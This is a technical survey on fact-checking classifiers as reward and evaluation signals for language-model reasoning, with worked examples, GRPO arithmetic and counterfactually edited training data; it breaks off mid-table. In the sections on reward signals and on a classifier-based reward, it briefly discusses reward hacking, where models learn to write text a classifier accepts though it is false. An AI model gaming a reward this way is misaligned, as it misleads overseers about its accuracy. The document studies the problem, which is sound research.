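# Fact-checking classifiers as reward and evaluation signals for language-model reasoning, and the use of counterfactually edited training data

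## Factual errors in model reasoning and the classifiers that look for them

A fact-checking classifier is a model trained to predict whether a piece of text is factually correct, or whether a given source supports it. Researchers now apply these classifiers to the reasoning that large language models write before giving an answer, both to measure how often it contains factual errors and to train the models to make fewer. Because labelled examples of false reasoning are scarce, developers often make their own by taking true text and changing one fact to make it false.

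The text before the answer needs its own check because a right answer does not vouch for it. Take the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year after Albert Einstein, and this response:

1. Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921, for the theory of relativity.
2. The prize for 1922 went to Niels Bohr.

Answer: Niels Bohr.

The answer is correct, but the first line is false because the prize committee singled out Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. *Trustworthy Reasoning* (Jiao, Zhang and Li, 2025) uses the same question with two true lines. The only substantive change here is the wording about relativity.

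The *reasoning chain* is everything between the question and the final answer, and a *step* is a segment of it that a checker judges separately. Developers have some choice in where a step ends. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes how some split the chain at sentences or blank lines, while others prompt a language model to find the breaks. The choice matters because a single verdict has to cover everything in a step, and the first step above contains both a true date and a false reason.

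The claim about relativity is a *factual error*, a false statement about the world. If a model or a person wrote it without being asked to make an error, it is a *natural error*. Someone could also plant an error by replacing "Niels Bohr" in the second step with "Max Planck". That edit is an *entity substitution*, which replaces a name, date or place with another of the same type. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds slightly edited copies of examples to the training data, where the edit changes the correct label from true to false.

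### False, invalid, unsupported, unfaithful

Four different complaints about a chain tend to run together in this literature, and a fact-checking classifier addresses only some of them.

A false statement is wrong about the world regardless of context, while an invalid inference draws a conclusion that does not follow from earlier statements. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a chain that correctly states Einstein's birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, then puts his death in 1965. Both premises are true, but the addition is wrong. The conclusion is also false, so one step can contain both faults, but they need different repairs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, record them separately for that reason, since a checker has to return to the source for a bad premise and to the calculation for a bad inference. People can tell the two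 apart, but not perfectly. Two annotators who independently labelled 334 steps for that survey reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on unsupported premises and 0.73 on invalid inferences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Whether a statement is supported depends on the source it is checked against. If the supplied document is a biography of Einstein that never mentions Bohr, the second step of the Nobel chain is true but unsupported. A document that contains a mistake can also support a false statement. Yu and colleagues caution that failing to find a source in an open-ended search leaves a claim unknown rather than false.

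The last complaint is that the stated steps may not be how the model reached its answer. It might retrieve "Niels Bohr" directly from memory and write the two steps without relying on them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a chain faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. They propose testing this by changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking statements one by one can't replace this test, because a chain can fail it even if every statement is true, and can pass it while relying on a false one.

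Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" is used both for this property and for agreement with the question or the earlier steps. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely, but in most of the work below it means content that is false or unsupported.

### What the classifier takes in and puts out

Jiao and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning small language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It takes an instruction, the question and the reasoning chain as input, and outputs "True" or "False" in a fixed format. It is a *closed-book classifier*, meaning that it receives no encyclopedia article or search result, so its verdict depends on the information stored in its weights.

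An *evidence-grounded classifier* takes a source as well as a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) defines one as a function M(D, c) of a document D and a claim c, which returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The model produces a continuous score, and a threshold (0.5 by default) turns the score into a verdict. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but also rejects more supported ones. If there are several documents, the claim passes if any one of them supports it. The function returns 0 both when a document contradicts the claim and when it doesn't address it, though a reader might want to distinguish the two.

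How good is such a classifier? The usual answers all derive from four counts. These are for the best classifier that Jiao and colleagues trained, on 1,000 test examples, where the false text consists of chains with substituted entities:

| | Output "True" | Output "False" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 116 | 15 | 131 |
| False text | 13 | 856 | 869 |

*Precision*, the share of accepted text that is correct, is 116 of 129, or 89.9%. *Recall*, the share of correct text that the classifier accepts, is 116 of 131, or 88.5%. Since correct text is the "positive" class in this table, recall is the same as the *clean pass rate*. The *error pass rate*, the share of false text that the classifier accepts, is 13 of 869, or 1.5%. Treating errors as the positive class would give 98.3% precision and 98.5% recall from the same four counts, so precision and recall are hard to interpret without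 knowing which class is positive.

The classifier's accuracy is 97.2%, but this overstates how well it performs. Most of the test set is false text, so a program that always answered "False" would score 86.9%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of correct text accepted and the share of false text rejected. The classifier scores 93.5% on this measure, and the program would score 50%.

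Evidence-grounded classifiers commonly report balanced accuracy. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labelled claims paired with documents, against 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Without the rationale, its score fell to 57.5%. The 78.1 is not comparable with the 93.5 for closed-book checking, because the claims in LLM-AggreFact come mostly from language models, with no errors injected, while the false text in the table above was all made by deliberate edits.

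### Measuring with the verdict and training on it

A classifier's verdicts can be used to evaluate a model or to train it. In evaluation, a researcher runs the classifier over every step a model wrote and reports the share it accepts. Classifier errors make that number misleading but don't change the model. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts become a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Classifier errors then affect the model itself, which can learn to produce text the classifier accepts even when it is wrong. Raising a reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

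*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds of reward by when they arrive. An *outcome reward* arrives once, at the end of the response, and depends on the final answer. Labels for it are easy to obtain, but it doesn't show which steps helped or hurt. A *step reward* arrives at the end of each step, which gives a denser signal but requires far more labelling.

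An outcome reward gives the relativity chain full credit. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues object to outcome rewards because they reinforce any fabrication that comes before a correct answer. This is not rare, at least in mathematics, where Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 51.8% rate of invalid chains behind correct answers on one olympiad-level problem set.

Some step rewards would miss the error, however. Many developers avoid hand labelling by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. Pan and colleagues call this a value-based reward and distinguish it from one based on correctness. The step about relativity would get a high value-based reward, because nearly every continuation from it still reaches the answer, Bohr. A fact-checking classifier gives a reward based on correctness.

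### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the work on rewarding factual reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The procedure samples a group of responses to the same question from the current model and scores each one. It then computes an *advantage* for each response *i*, a number for how much better or worse that response did than its group:

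$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. The update raises the probability of tokens (word fragments) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative advantage. It limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference copy.

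Suppose the model writes four responses of two steps each, and the reward is the share of steps that the classifier accepts. One response passes on both steps, two pass on one step, and the last passes on neither, so the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, so the standard deviation is about 0.354. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by this standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Another common convention divides the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four, which would make the first and last advantages about ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.

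The two half-false responses have an advantage of zero because their rewards equal the group average. In a worse group, with rewards 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the same half-false response would have an advantage of +1.73, and training would reinforce it, including its false step. Small gaps in reward also count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.52, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.48 yield the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so classifier noise can change the model as much as a real difference between responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the responses barely differ. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the group contributes only the penalty term. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* set a minimum value for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero or a number close to it.

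In the worked example, every token in a response shares one advantage, even though the classifier judged the steps separately. The factual reward of Jiao and colleagues likewise averages the step verdicts over the response. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that keeps the step rewards separate. It normalises them across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward. A false step near the end then lowers the advantage of the true steps before it but does not affect later steps.

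### Whether reasoning models make more factual errors

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, are better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors, but they do less well on facts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they can hallucinate more than other models on simpler tasks that call for little reasoning. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they report that studies disagree about the effect of training. One team found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while another found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after fine-tuning.

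The comparisons behind the pessimistic view are mostly between pairs of released models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks of long answers and found that the reasoning models' factual precision was lower by double digits on average. QwQ-32B scored 38.3, compared with 51.4 for its counterpart, and gave more detail. DeepSeek-R1 made more errors than its counterpart but gave less detail, so extra detail cannot fully explain the lower precision.

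Yu and colleagues doubt that such pairs can show whether better reasoning comes with less reliable facts, since data, rewards and optimisation all change together. They searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and lowered factual reliability, with other conditions matched. They found none, but they say this leaves the trade-off unresolved. In one group of 12 paired systems they discuss, all four pairs with fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved on two factual question sets, while the three pairs with reinforcement learning alone declined on one of those question sets.

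Hallucination rates differ much less when the model stays the same and only the amount of reasoning varies. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% to 8.1%, with the clearest rise on causal questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports higher rates for reasoning models than for others, but no increase from a larger reasoning budget. Where rates do change, much of the change comes from how often models attempt an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations at higher effort on the question set SimpleQA were on questions it had previously declined.

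Training recipe and readiness to answer therefore look like more likely causes than the length of the chain. Most of these figures come from grading answers, though, so they reveal little about the reasoning steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examined wrong responses by hand and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. It suggested that outcome rewards were the cause. If so, step-level checking would be the natural remedy.

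### Three views of how to check reasoning

Researchers who accept that diagnosis disagree about how to check the reasoning. Jiao and colleagues favour a closed-book classifier, trained on edited facts, that can score any step without a source. Ren and colleagues break the chain into individual facts and verify each against a knowledge source, which grounds each verdict in evidence but works only where evidence exists. A rival approach does not score the steps and instead rewards correct answers, abstention when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and consistency across repeated attempts.

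The choice between them depends on three questions. Do errors introduced by editing resemble natural errors closely enough for a classifier trained on edits to catch both? How closely does the share of reasoning steps a classifier accepts track the share that are true? Does training a model to satisfy the classifier make its reasoning more accurate, or only more likely to pass?

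## Why a classifier is trained on minimally edited facts

A classifier learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training data, and factual accuracy is rarely the easiest difference to learn. Suppose a developer takes true sentences from an encyclopedia and false ones from the output of a weak language model. The encyclopedia sentences often contain exact dates, while the others tend to be vague. A classifier can then do well by checking for a date, and testing won't reveal the problem if the test sentences come from the same two sources.

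Counterfactual augmentation removes this shortcut because each edited copy changes only the decisive fact. If the original statement contains a date, so does the copy, but one statement is true and the other false, so the presence of a date no longer helps the classifier tell them apart. The same applies to length, tone, topic and anything else the edit leaves alone. The method's main advantage is that it also removes shortcuts nobody has noticed, whereas a developer who rebalances the data must first know what the shortcuts are.

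### A worked example

In an example set of 100 sentences, half are true. An exact date appears in 40 of the 50 true sentences and 10 of the 50 false ones. If the classifier judged only by the facts stored in its weights, it would be right 70% of the time, whether or not the sentence has a date. The fact determines whether a sentence is true, and the date is only accidentally correlated with that.

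Judging by the date alone would be right 80% of the time, so when the two signals disagree, the date is more likely to be right. When they agree, both give the same verdict. The most accurate classifier for this data therefore always follows the date, and the facts in its weights never change its verdict.

Now add an edited copy of every sentence, with the fact changed and the date left in place:

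| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date, original | 40 | 10 |
| Exact date, edited copy | 10 | 40 |
| No date, original | 10 | 40 |
| No date, edited copy | 40 | 10 |

Half of the sentences with a date are now true, and so are half of those without one. The date predicts nothing, so the best the classifier can do is rely on the facts it holds. Its accuracy compares with that of the date-following classifier as follows:

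| Test text | Trained on originals only | Trained on originals and edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences from the same sources | 80% | 70% |
| A source where dates are equally common in true and false text | 50% | 70% |
| Edited copies | 20% | 70% |

Training on minimally edited facts lowers the classifier's performance on familiar text by ten points, so it is a poor choice if the classifier will only see such text. It is still worth doing when the classifier supplies a reward, because the model being trained could otherwise raise its score by adding dates.

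The date was useful only because the classifier's hold on the facts was unreliable. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derive the same result for a linear model. In their set-up, a hidden background factor *z* influences both the decisive feature x₁ and the accidental feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label *y*:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

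The *u* terms are independent random noise. A least-squares fit gives x₂ a weight of zero, provided that the measurements of x₁ are exact. Suppose instead that they contain random error with variance s². With *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances set to 1, the formulas for the two weights reduce to

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s^2}{3 + 2s^2}$$

An error variance of 1 gives a weight of 0.6 to the decisive feature and 0.2 to the accidental one. An error variance of 4 gives 0.27 and 0.36, so the accidental feature now has the larger weight. If an editor sets x₁ independently of the background factor, the accidental feature is no longer correlated with the label, and its weight is zero however large the error.

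Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of text has an effect similar to measurement error, though text has no literal measurement error and they concede that this part of their argument is speculative. The comparison suits closed-book classifiers fairly well. They represent obscure facts poorly, so accidental features should matter most when they judge claims about those facts.

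### Edited film reviews and contrast sets

The founding experiment dealt with opinions. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a sports film's scene and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

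The team then trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on their revised versions, or on both. The table gives accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), which here is a simple classifier based on word counts, and for BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018:

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
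| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The fair comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered the SVM's score by 1.4 points on original reviews and raised it by 33 on revised ones. For BERT, the loss was 1.7 points and the gain was 9, so the shortcuts were a smaller problem for the pre-trained model. The weights of the simple classifiers showed some of the shortcuts. Training on the originals alone led them to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change these words, so the words appeared with both labels in the combined data and stopped being predictive.

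Training on revised reviews would be expected to help with revised reviews, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training with the revisions and 80.0% after training with the same number of originals. On Yelp reviews, it scored 89.4% and 85.3%. Across five classifiers and three outside datasets, the revisions helped in 14 of 15 cases.

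Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task is much closer to checking a claim against a source. A classifier that saw only the second sentence still reached 60.2% accuracy after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. When it was trained on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, its accuracy fell to 44.0%. Always guessing the most common label would give 34.7%, so the classifier could still infer some labels from the second sentence alone.

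If editors change the decisive words, then replacing those words with random ones should hurt a classifier more than replacing the rest, especially on unfamiliar text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the training reviews in their 2020 paper. When they replaced all the words that editors had marked or changed, an SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words, it fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points in the first case and 13.6 in the second, so some of the words the editors left alone were useful too.

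The same kind of edit can also be used to test a classifier. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a *contrast set* as a group of examples that closely resemble a given test example but typically have a different correct label. A model's *contrast consistency* is the share of these sets in which it labels every example correctly, including the original. This is a much stricter measure than accuracy. In the worked example, the classifier that follows dates gives both sentences in a pair the same verdict, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy over the pairs is 50%, and its consistency is 0%.

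The team built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 86.1% on the original test to 71.1% on the edited examples, and consistency was 59.0%. On a reading-comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and consistency was 39.0%. The edited examples were not simply harder, since people scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On one reading task, however, people's score fell by nearly seven points.

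Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only show that a model fails, because a model that passes might still fail on a nearby example that nobody wrote. They also kept contrast sets out of the training data, since a model could learn new shortcuts from the edits. Developers of fact-checking classifiers usually give up this safeguard by training on edited examples. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested their classifier on the same kind of entity substitution.

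### From opinions to facts

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, were the first to train a factual-consistency classifier on edited text on a large scale. Their classifier, FactCC, checks whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the article it summarises. They had noticed that summarisation models mostly make errors with names, numbers and pronouns, so they wrote a rule-based program to introduce such errors into sentences from news articles. It swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". The altered sentences were labelled "inconsistent", and untouched and paraphrased sentences were labelled "consistent". This produced 1,003,355 training examples without any human labelling.

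FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarisation models. The same base model scored only 51.51% and 52.07%, barely better than guessing, after training on two large human-labelled datasets for related tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because FactCC had also trained on the same kind of news article used in the test. The 74.15% figure is also imprecise. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists FactCC at 72.65% on the same test set. The set contains only 62 inconsistent sentences, so a different verdict on two of them would account for the gap.

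A later dataset, VitaminC, changes the evidence and keeps the claim the same. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces the dataset, which draws on Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. In one revision, an editor updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Toyota had sold more than five million is false under the old sentence and true under the new one. Since the same claim appears with both labels, a classifier can't determine the label from the claim's wording alone. Schuster et al. confirmed this by training a classifier on only the claims. It scored 50% on the claims from real revisions, no better than always answering "supported", whereas a similar classifier had reached 61.7% on FEVER, an older fact-verification dataset.

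The team collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out roughly 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve facts. Annotators judged that 107,056 of these (35%) did. Seventy English speakers then wrote two opposing claims for each revision where possible, which yielded 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Annotators produced another 163,180 pairs by rewriting evidence sentences from FEVER.

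A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed to contradict its original answer. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% but lowered accuracy on FEVER from 95.1% to 94.2%. A larger version of the model also improved from 72.6% to 80.9% on claims that other teams designed to fool classifiers trained on FEVER.

A closed-book classifier can't benefit from this design because it has no evidence to edit. The same sentence can't be true in one training example and false in another, so the edit has to go into the sentence itself, where the classifier can see it. Pairing the original sentence with the edited one rules out every shortcut except those that come from the edit. For example, if the names that a program swaps in are rarer than the ones it takes out, rarity becomes an accidental feature.

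### What the edits cost and how their labels go wrong

These three projects relied on human rewriting, automatic substitution and mined revisions. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) instead used a language model to write six types of error into solutions to mathematics problems. Three are contradictions of the question, the instructions or an earlier step. The others are miscalculations, statements that contradict known facts, and fabrications that nobody could verify. For each step of a correct solution, the model first decides whether the step could contain a given type of error, since a line of pure arithmetic, for example, has no fact to falsify. If it could, the model receives the solution so far, instructions for that type and two worked examples, and writes a wrong next step.

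The four methods differ widely in what they cost:

| Method | Project | Scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rewrite the text | Kaushik and colleagues | 1,707 training reviews and 6,664 revised sentence pairs | $0.65 per revision and $10,778 in total |
| Rules swap names and numbers | Kryściński and colleagues | 1,003,355 examples | Computing and machine translation |
| People check and use Wikipedia revisions | Schuster and colleagues | 325,724 pairs | Reading 304,671 sentences and writing the claims |
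| A language model writes errors of named types | Li and colleagues | 12,000 examples per dataset | Running a 70-billion-parameter model |

Li and colleagues estimated that using commercial models for 12,000 examples would have cost over $400. That is a little over three cents per example, about a twentieth of what the film-review editors earned per revision.

Human rewriting produces the most trustworthy labels if someone checks the work. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews, either as spam or because the opinion hadn't changed, and discarded about 9% of the inference data. People also disagree about what to edit. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5%, so a text may have several decisive features, and an edit may change only some of them. Editing facts takes more care than editing reviews because the editor has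 to know that the new statement is false. Gardner and colleagues recommend leaving the work to a dataset's own authors, who needed one to three minutes per example for most of their datasets.

Automatically edited training data can help a classifier less than additional unedited data. Kaushik and colleagues compared human revisions with the output of four automatic systems for reversing the opinion in a review. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% when trained with the human revisions, 78.4% with the best automatic ones, and 80.0% with more original reviews instead. Those systems predate current language models, which write far more fluently. But the problem Gardner and colleagues identify remains, that a program usually has to be able to do the task already to change a label reliably.

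Entity substitution avoids this difficulty by assuming that every swap makes the sentence false, but some swaps don't. If Henri Becquerel's name replaces Marie Curie's in the true sentence "Marie Curie won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", the rule labels the new sentence false, even though Becquerel shared that prize. Changing "Einstein received his Nobel Prize in 1921" to "1922" makes the sentence more accurate, because the committee held the 1921 prize over and awarded it in November 1922. In an example from Cao and colleagues, an article reports that 100 people on a cruise ship fell ill, including 95 passengers. Their program changed "100 passengers and crew members" to "95 passengers and crew members", which is wrong only because it mentions the crew.

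Even a low rate of such mistakes matters when a classifier seems nearly perfect. Jiao and colleagues' best classifier accepted only 1.5% of the chains with substituted entities. If 1.5% of the substitutions had left the chain true, all of those acceptances could have been correct.

A swap can also be too easy to spot. FactCC's rules put people, places and institutions in one group, and one published example turns the football coach Guy Luzon into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A classifier can reject that without using the article. Cao and colleagues only swap entities of the same type, which makes the result more plausible but also more likely to be true, since two physicists named in the same article, for example, may well have shared a prize. Even plausible swaps differ from natural errors. A model that Cao and colleagues trained to undo swaps corrected 62% of artificial errors but only 18%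 of real ones.

With mined revisions, the labels come from people who see both versions of the evidence. On a sample of 2,000 pairs from VitaminC, four sets of labels agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. The labels hold only relative to the evidence. Sales of 4.7 million were correct when a Wikipedia editor first entered them, so treating old versions as false would teach a closed-book classifier that outdated statements had never been true. The method also favours facts that change often. By hand count, about 48% of the claims from real revisions concern quantities, compared with 9% of those from rewritten FEVER evidence. This is an advantage for some purposes. For example, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) discards the rewritten third of VitaminC and uses the real revisions as a source of paired examples that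 differ in a number.

When a language model writes the errors, the labels come from its instructions, so a label is wrong if the model makes a different mistake from the one requested or none at all. Even when the model complies, a "fabrication" is defined as unverifiable, which doesn't make it false. The edits also aren't minimal. In the data of Li and colleagues, the correct steps come from reference solutions and the wrong ones from Llama-3-70B, so a classifier could learn to tell the two sources apart instead of detecting errors. Li and colleagues also tested on ChatGPT solutions that five experts had labelled step by step. The results followed the same pattern as on the artificial data, which is evidence that the classifiers didn't rely only on style.

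Labelling errors by type seems to help. Classifiers trained on named error types picked a correct solution 58% of the time when choosing the best of 64 for each problem in a hard mathematics set. A classifier trained on the same data with only right-or-wrong labels did so 54% of the time. The trained classifiers did worse on factual errors, catching 63.5% of fabricated steps, while GPT-3.5 caught 92% and Claude 3 Haiku 99% with just a prompt. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller models' limited knowledge of the world. Edited data can discourage a classifier from using the wrong features, but a few thousand examples can't teach it the facts it lacks.

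### Edits that leave the label unchanged

If every original sentence in a training set is true and every edited copy is false, any trace of editing predicts the label. Even careful editing leaves traces. In one experiment, BERT distinguished original film reviews from human revisions with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This did little harm there because the editors worked in both directions, so a revised review was as likely to be positive as negative, but a dataset made only by corrupting true text lacks this protection.

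A classifier trained only on harmful edits may also learn to treat any departure from a familiar sentence as an error. It would then correctly reject "The prize for 1922 went to Max Planck" but might also reject "Bohr received the physics prize for 1922", which is true but worded differently. Such mistakes lower the clean pass rate on correct text in unfamiliar wording.

The remedy for both problems is to include edits that don't change the label. Kryściński and colleagues made paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back. They then applied their harmful swaps to both the originals and the paraphrases, so the marks of machine translation appeared with both labels. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, a 2022 thesis on fact verification, edits the evidence without needing a human annotator. Removing information that the claim depends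 on changes the label to "not enough information", while adding an irrelevant sentence leaves the label unchanged.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its method, Crome, first identifies the attributes that should affect the score for a given task. A language model then writes "causal" pairs, in which the answers differ in quality on only one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to prefer the better answer. Causal pairs alone would not teach the reward model to ignore other features, so Crome adds "neutral" pairs. In some, the two answers have the same substance but different surface features. In others, both answers are paired with an unrelated question, which makes the attributes that normally matter irrelevant.

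Adding harmless edits may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on traces of editing. Suppose there are 100 true originals and 100 false copies, and 60 of the copies show some trace of the swap. A classifier that rejects only text with a trace accepts all of the true text and rejects 60% of the false text, for a balanced accuracy of 80% without using any facts. Adding 100 harmless edits, 60 of them with the same trace, lowers this to 65%. It falls to 50% only if the developer also drops the untouched originals, so that the trace is equally common in true and false text.

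Paraphrasing doesn't achieve this balance for swaps, because a paraphrase leaves different traces from a swapped name. The true class needs swaps that leave the sentence true, such as replacing Marie Curie with Becquerel. A rule that labels every swap false mislabels that sentence, which with the correct label would be the kind of example the data lacks.

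## The case for a classifier that judges steps without evidence

Some developers accept the risk of mislabelled swaps because the resulting classifier can judge any step without needing a source. Within a few lines, a chain might include a drug's side effects, a point of contract law and the year a company opened, with no document supplied for any of them. Jiao and colleagues object to methods that depend on outside knowledge because it isn't always available or reliable. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar objection to retrieval, since the search limits its speed and the knowledge base limits its coverage.

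Looking up evidence also takes a lot of time and computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can contain tens of claims, and that checking each one takes several searches and calls to a language model. Reinforcement learning multiplies this work. For example, a training run with 200 updates, each on 64 questions with eight responses per question and ten steps per response, produces just over a million steps, and each step needs a verdict before the next update can begin. A small classifier can judge a step by processing it once and generating a few tokens.

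Jiao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning can encourage a model to "pretend to know", and that a model that has written one false step often justifies it instead of correcting it. They therefore want to improve the model's own factual reasoning, which would help even when no source exists.

### Making the training data

The RELIANCE system covers everything from making edited data to training other models on the classifier's verdicts. Its developers collected over 20,000 Wikipedia entries and extracted about 6,000 samples containing names, places and organisations. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, turned each sample into a question with a written chain of reasoning. The developers labelled every chain as true.

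To make the false chains, the team ran an entity recogniser, a program that finds names, dates and similar items in text and sorts them by type. It found more than 46,000 distinct entities of 18 types. A script then randomly substituted entities in the chains, and the team labelled every altered chain false.

In the published example, the original text gives Adelaide Anne Procter's dates as 30 October 1825 to 2 February 1864 and describes her as an English poet and philanthropist. The edited copy attaches the same dates and description to Gene Wilder, the American film actor. The grammar, length and tone stay the same, as counterfactual augmentation requires. But Wilder lived in a different century and had a different profession, so a classifier that has learned basic facts about him can reject the sentence without any information about Procter.

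People, dates and organisations make up 62% of the entities. Numbers, quantities, sums of money, percentages, clock times and rankings make up less than 4%. If the random swaps followed these proportions, the classifier was trained on many wrong names and very few wrong figures. VitaminC has the opposite emphasis, with many claims about quantities.

The procedure produced 38,539 samples, each with a question, a chain and a label. About 6,000 of the chains were originals, so false samples outnumber true ones by roughly five to one.

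### Training the classifier

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned five small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct label:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, x_i is the input for example *i*, y_i is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss on an example is about 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

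The team didn't adjust all of the weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction needs only 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training so few numbers takes fewer computing resources. It also limits how much the model forgets, which was one of the team's reasons for choosing this method. Forgetting would be especially harmful here because a closed-book classifier has no source of facts other than what the model has already learned.

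The team compared fine-tuning with two ways of using the same models unchanged. One was to ask for a verdict directly, and the other was to ask the model to reason before giving it (chain-of-thought prompting). Each cell below gives accuracy first and then balanced accuracy, which follows from the published counts:

| Base model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
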